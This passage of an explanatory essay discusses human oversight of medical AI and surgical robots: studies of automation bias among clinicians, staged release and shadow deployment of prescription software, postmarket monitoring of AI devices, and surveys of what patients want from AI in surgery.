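Explanations have not protected clinicians from a bad model's errors either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also displayed heat maps of the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Some of these maps highlighted areas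 unrelated to the disease, which should have warned the clinicians.

Making people think before they see the machine's answer works somewhat better. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), volunteers chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait, and some saw the suggestion only if they requested it. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. A surgeon could mark where she would place the needle before the robot displays its plan, but she would probably resent doing this for every patient, so it makes sense to reserve the step for decisions where an error would be grave.

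### Staged release

Staged release means giving an AI system more independence only as evidence about it accumulates. In Utah's trial of the prescription software Doctronic, for example, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

If agreement stays at the 91% seen in the first five months, physicians would hold up about 22 of every 250 recommended renewals to ask for more information. Whether this is good enough to remove the physician depends on what the missing information would have revealed. The state should set the passing mark before it sees the results, because otherwise the checking will end after 250 renewals regardless of what it found.

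A sample of 250 is also too small to detect rare errors reliably. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). A serious error that happens once in 1,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing in the sample. Checking some renewals indefinitely, especially those of riskier medicines, would catch more of these errors than checking every renewal at the beginning and none afterwards.

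Automation bias may also have affected the physicians in the trial. They saw the software's recommendation before judging it, so the 91% agreement could partly reflect a tendency to defer to the software. A fairer test would have some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation.

The FDA's discussion paper includes a step that avoids this problem, called shadow deployment. The software runs on real patients' data, but nobody treating them sees the output, so researchers can compare it with what clinicians decided independently. This works well for prescriptions. A care robot could partly shadow a nurse by planning how to turn a resident while the nurse does it by hand, but this would not show how the resident reacts to the robot's arm. Testing that eventually requires physical contact, which should begin with volunteers who can speak and are willing to complain.

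Another idea in the paper is that the FDA would accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy whose clients include manufacturers that would save money, but its argument is reasonable for software that changes often and whose errors a doctor can reverse. The argument is much weaker for a robot that lifts or cuts, because monitoring detects an injury only after a patient has suffered it.

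Someone other than the manufacturer also needs to monitor AI devices, of which the FDA has authorised more than 1,600. On 3 December 2026, the non-profit ECRI (2026) announced that it had an FDA contract to track how these devices perform in American hospitals, using 12 months of data, and to test some of them itself. The results will be public, but they will not be available soon because hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. They will be most useful to patients if they include how often staff overrode a device and whether the staff were right.

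### What patients want

Patients seem to accept much help from AI in surgery as long as a surgeon remains in charge. *Attitudes of Patients and Their Relatives Toward Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery* (Palmisciano, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 107 patients and relatives at a neurosurgical centre. Most thought it appropriate for AI to interpret scans, help plan an operation and warn the surgeon of complications. Fewer supported partly autonomous surgery, and most did not think fully autonomous surgery was appropriate.

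Stai, Heller and colleagues (2020) surveyed 264 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair for *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Medicine*. Many were uncomfortable with automated surgery, and most believed that partly autonomous surgery was already taking place. The researchers treated this belief as a misconception, although a few bone-milling robots already carried out a surgeon's plan by themselves. The respondents were fairgoers, not patients awaiting surgery. Opinions may also have shifted, since both surveys predate the robots that now learn from demonstrations.

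When patients want a surgeon to stay in control, they presumably imagine someone who would notice a mistake and step in, not a tired person who approves the robot's plan in ten seconds. Telling them in a consent form that "your surgeon will supervise the robot at all times" may therefore reassure them more than the evidence justifies. It would be more honest to tell them which steps the robot performs by itself, what the surgeon does during those steps and how often she has had to take over.
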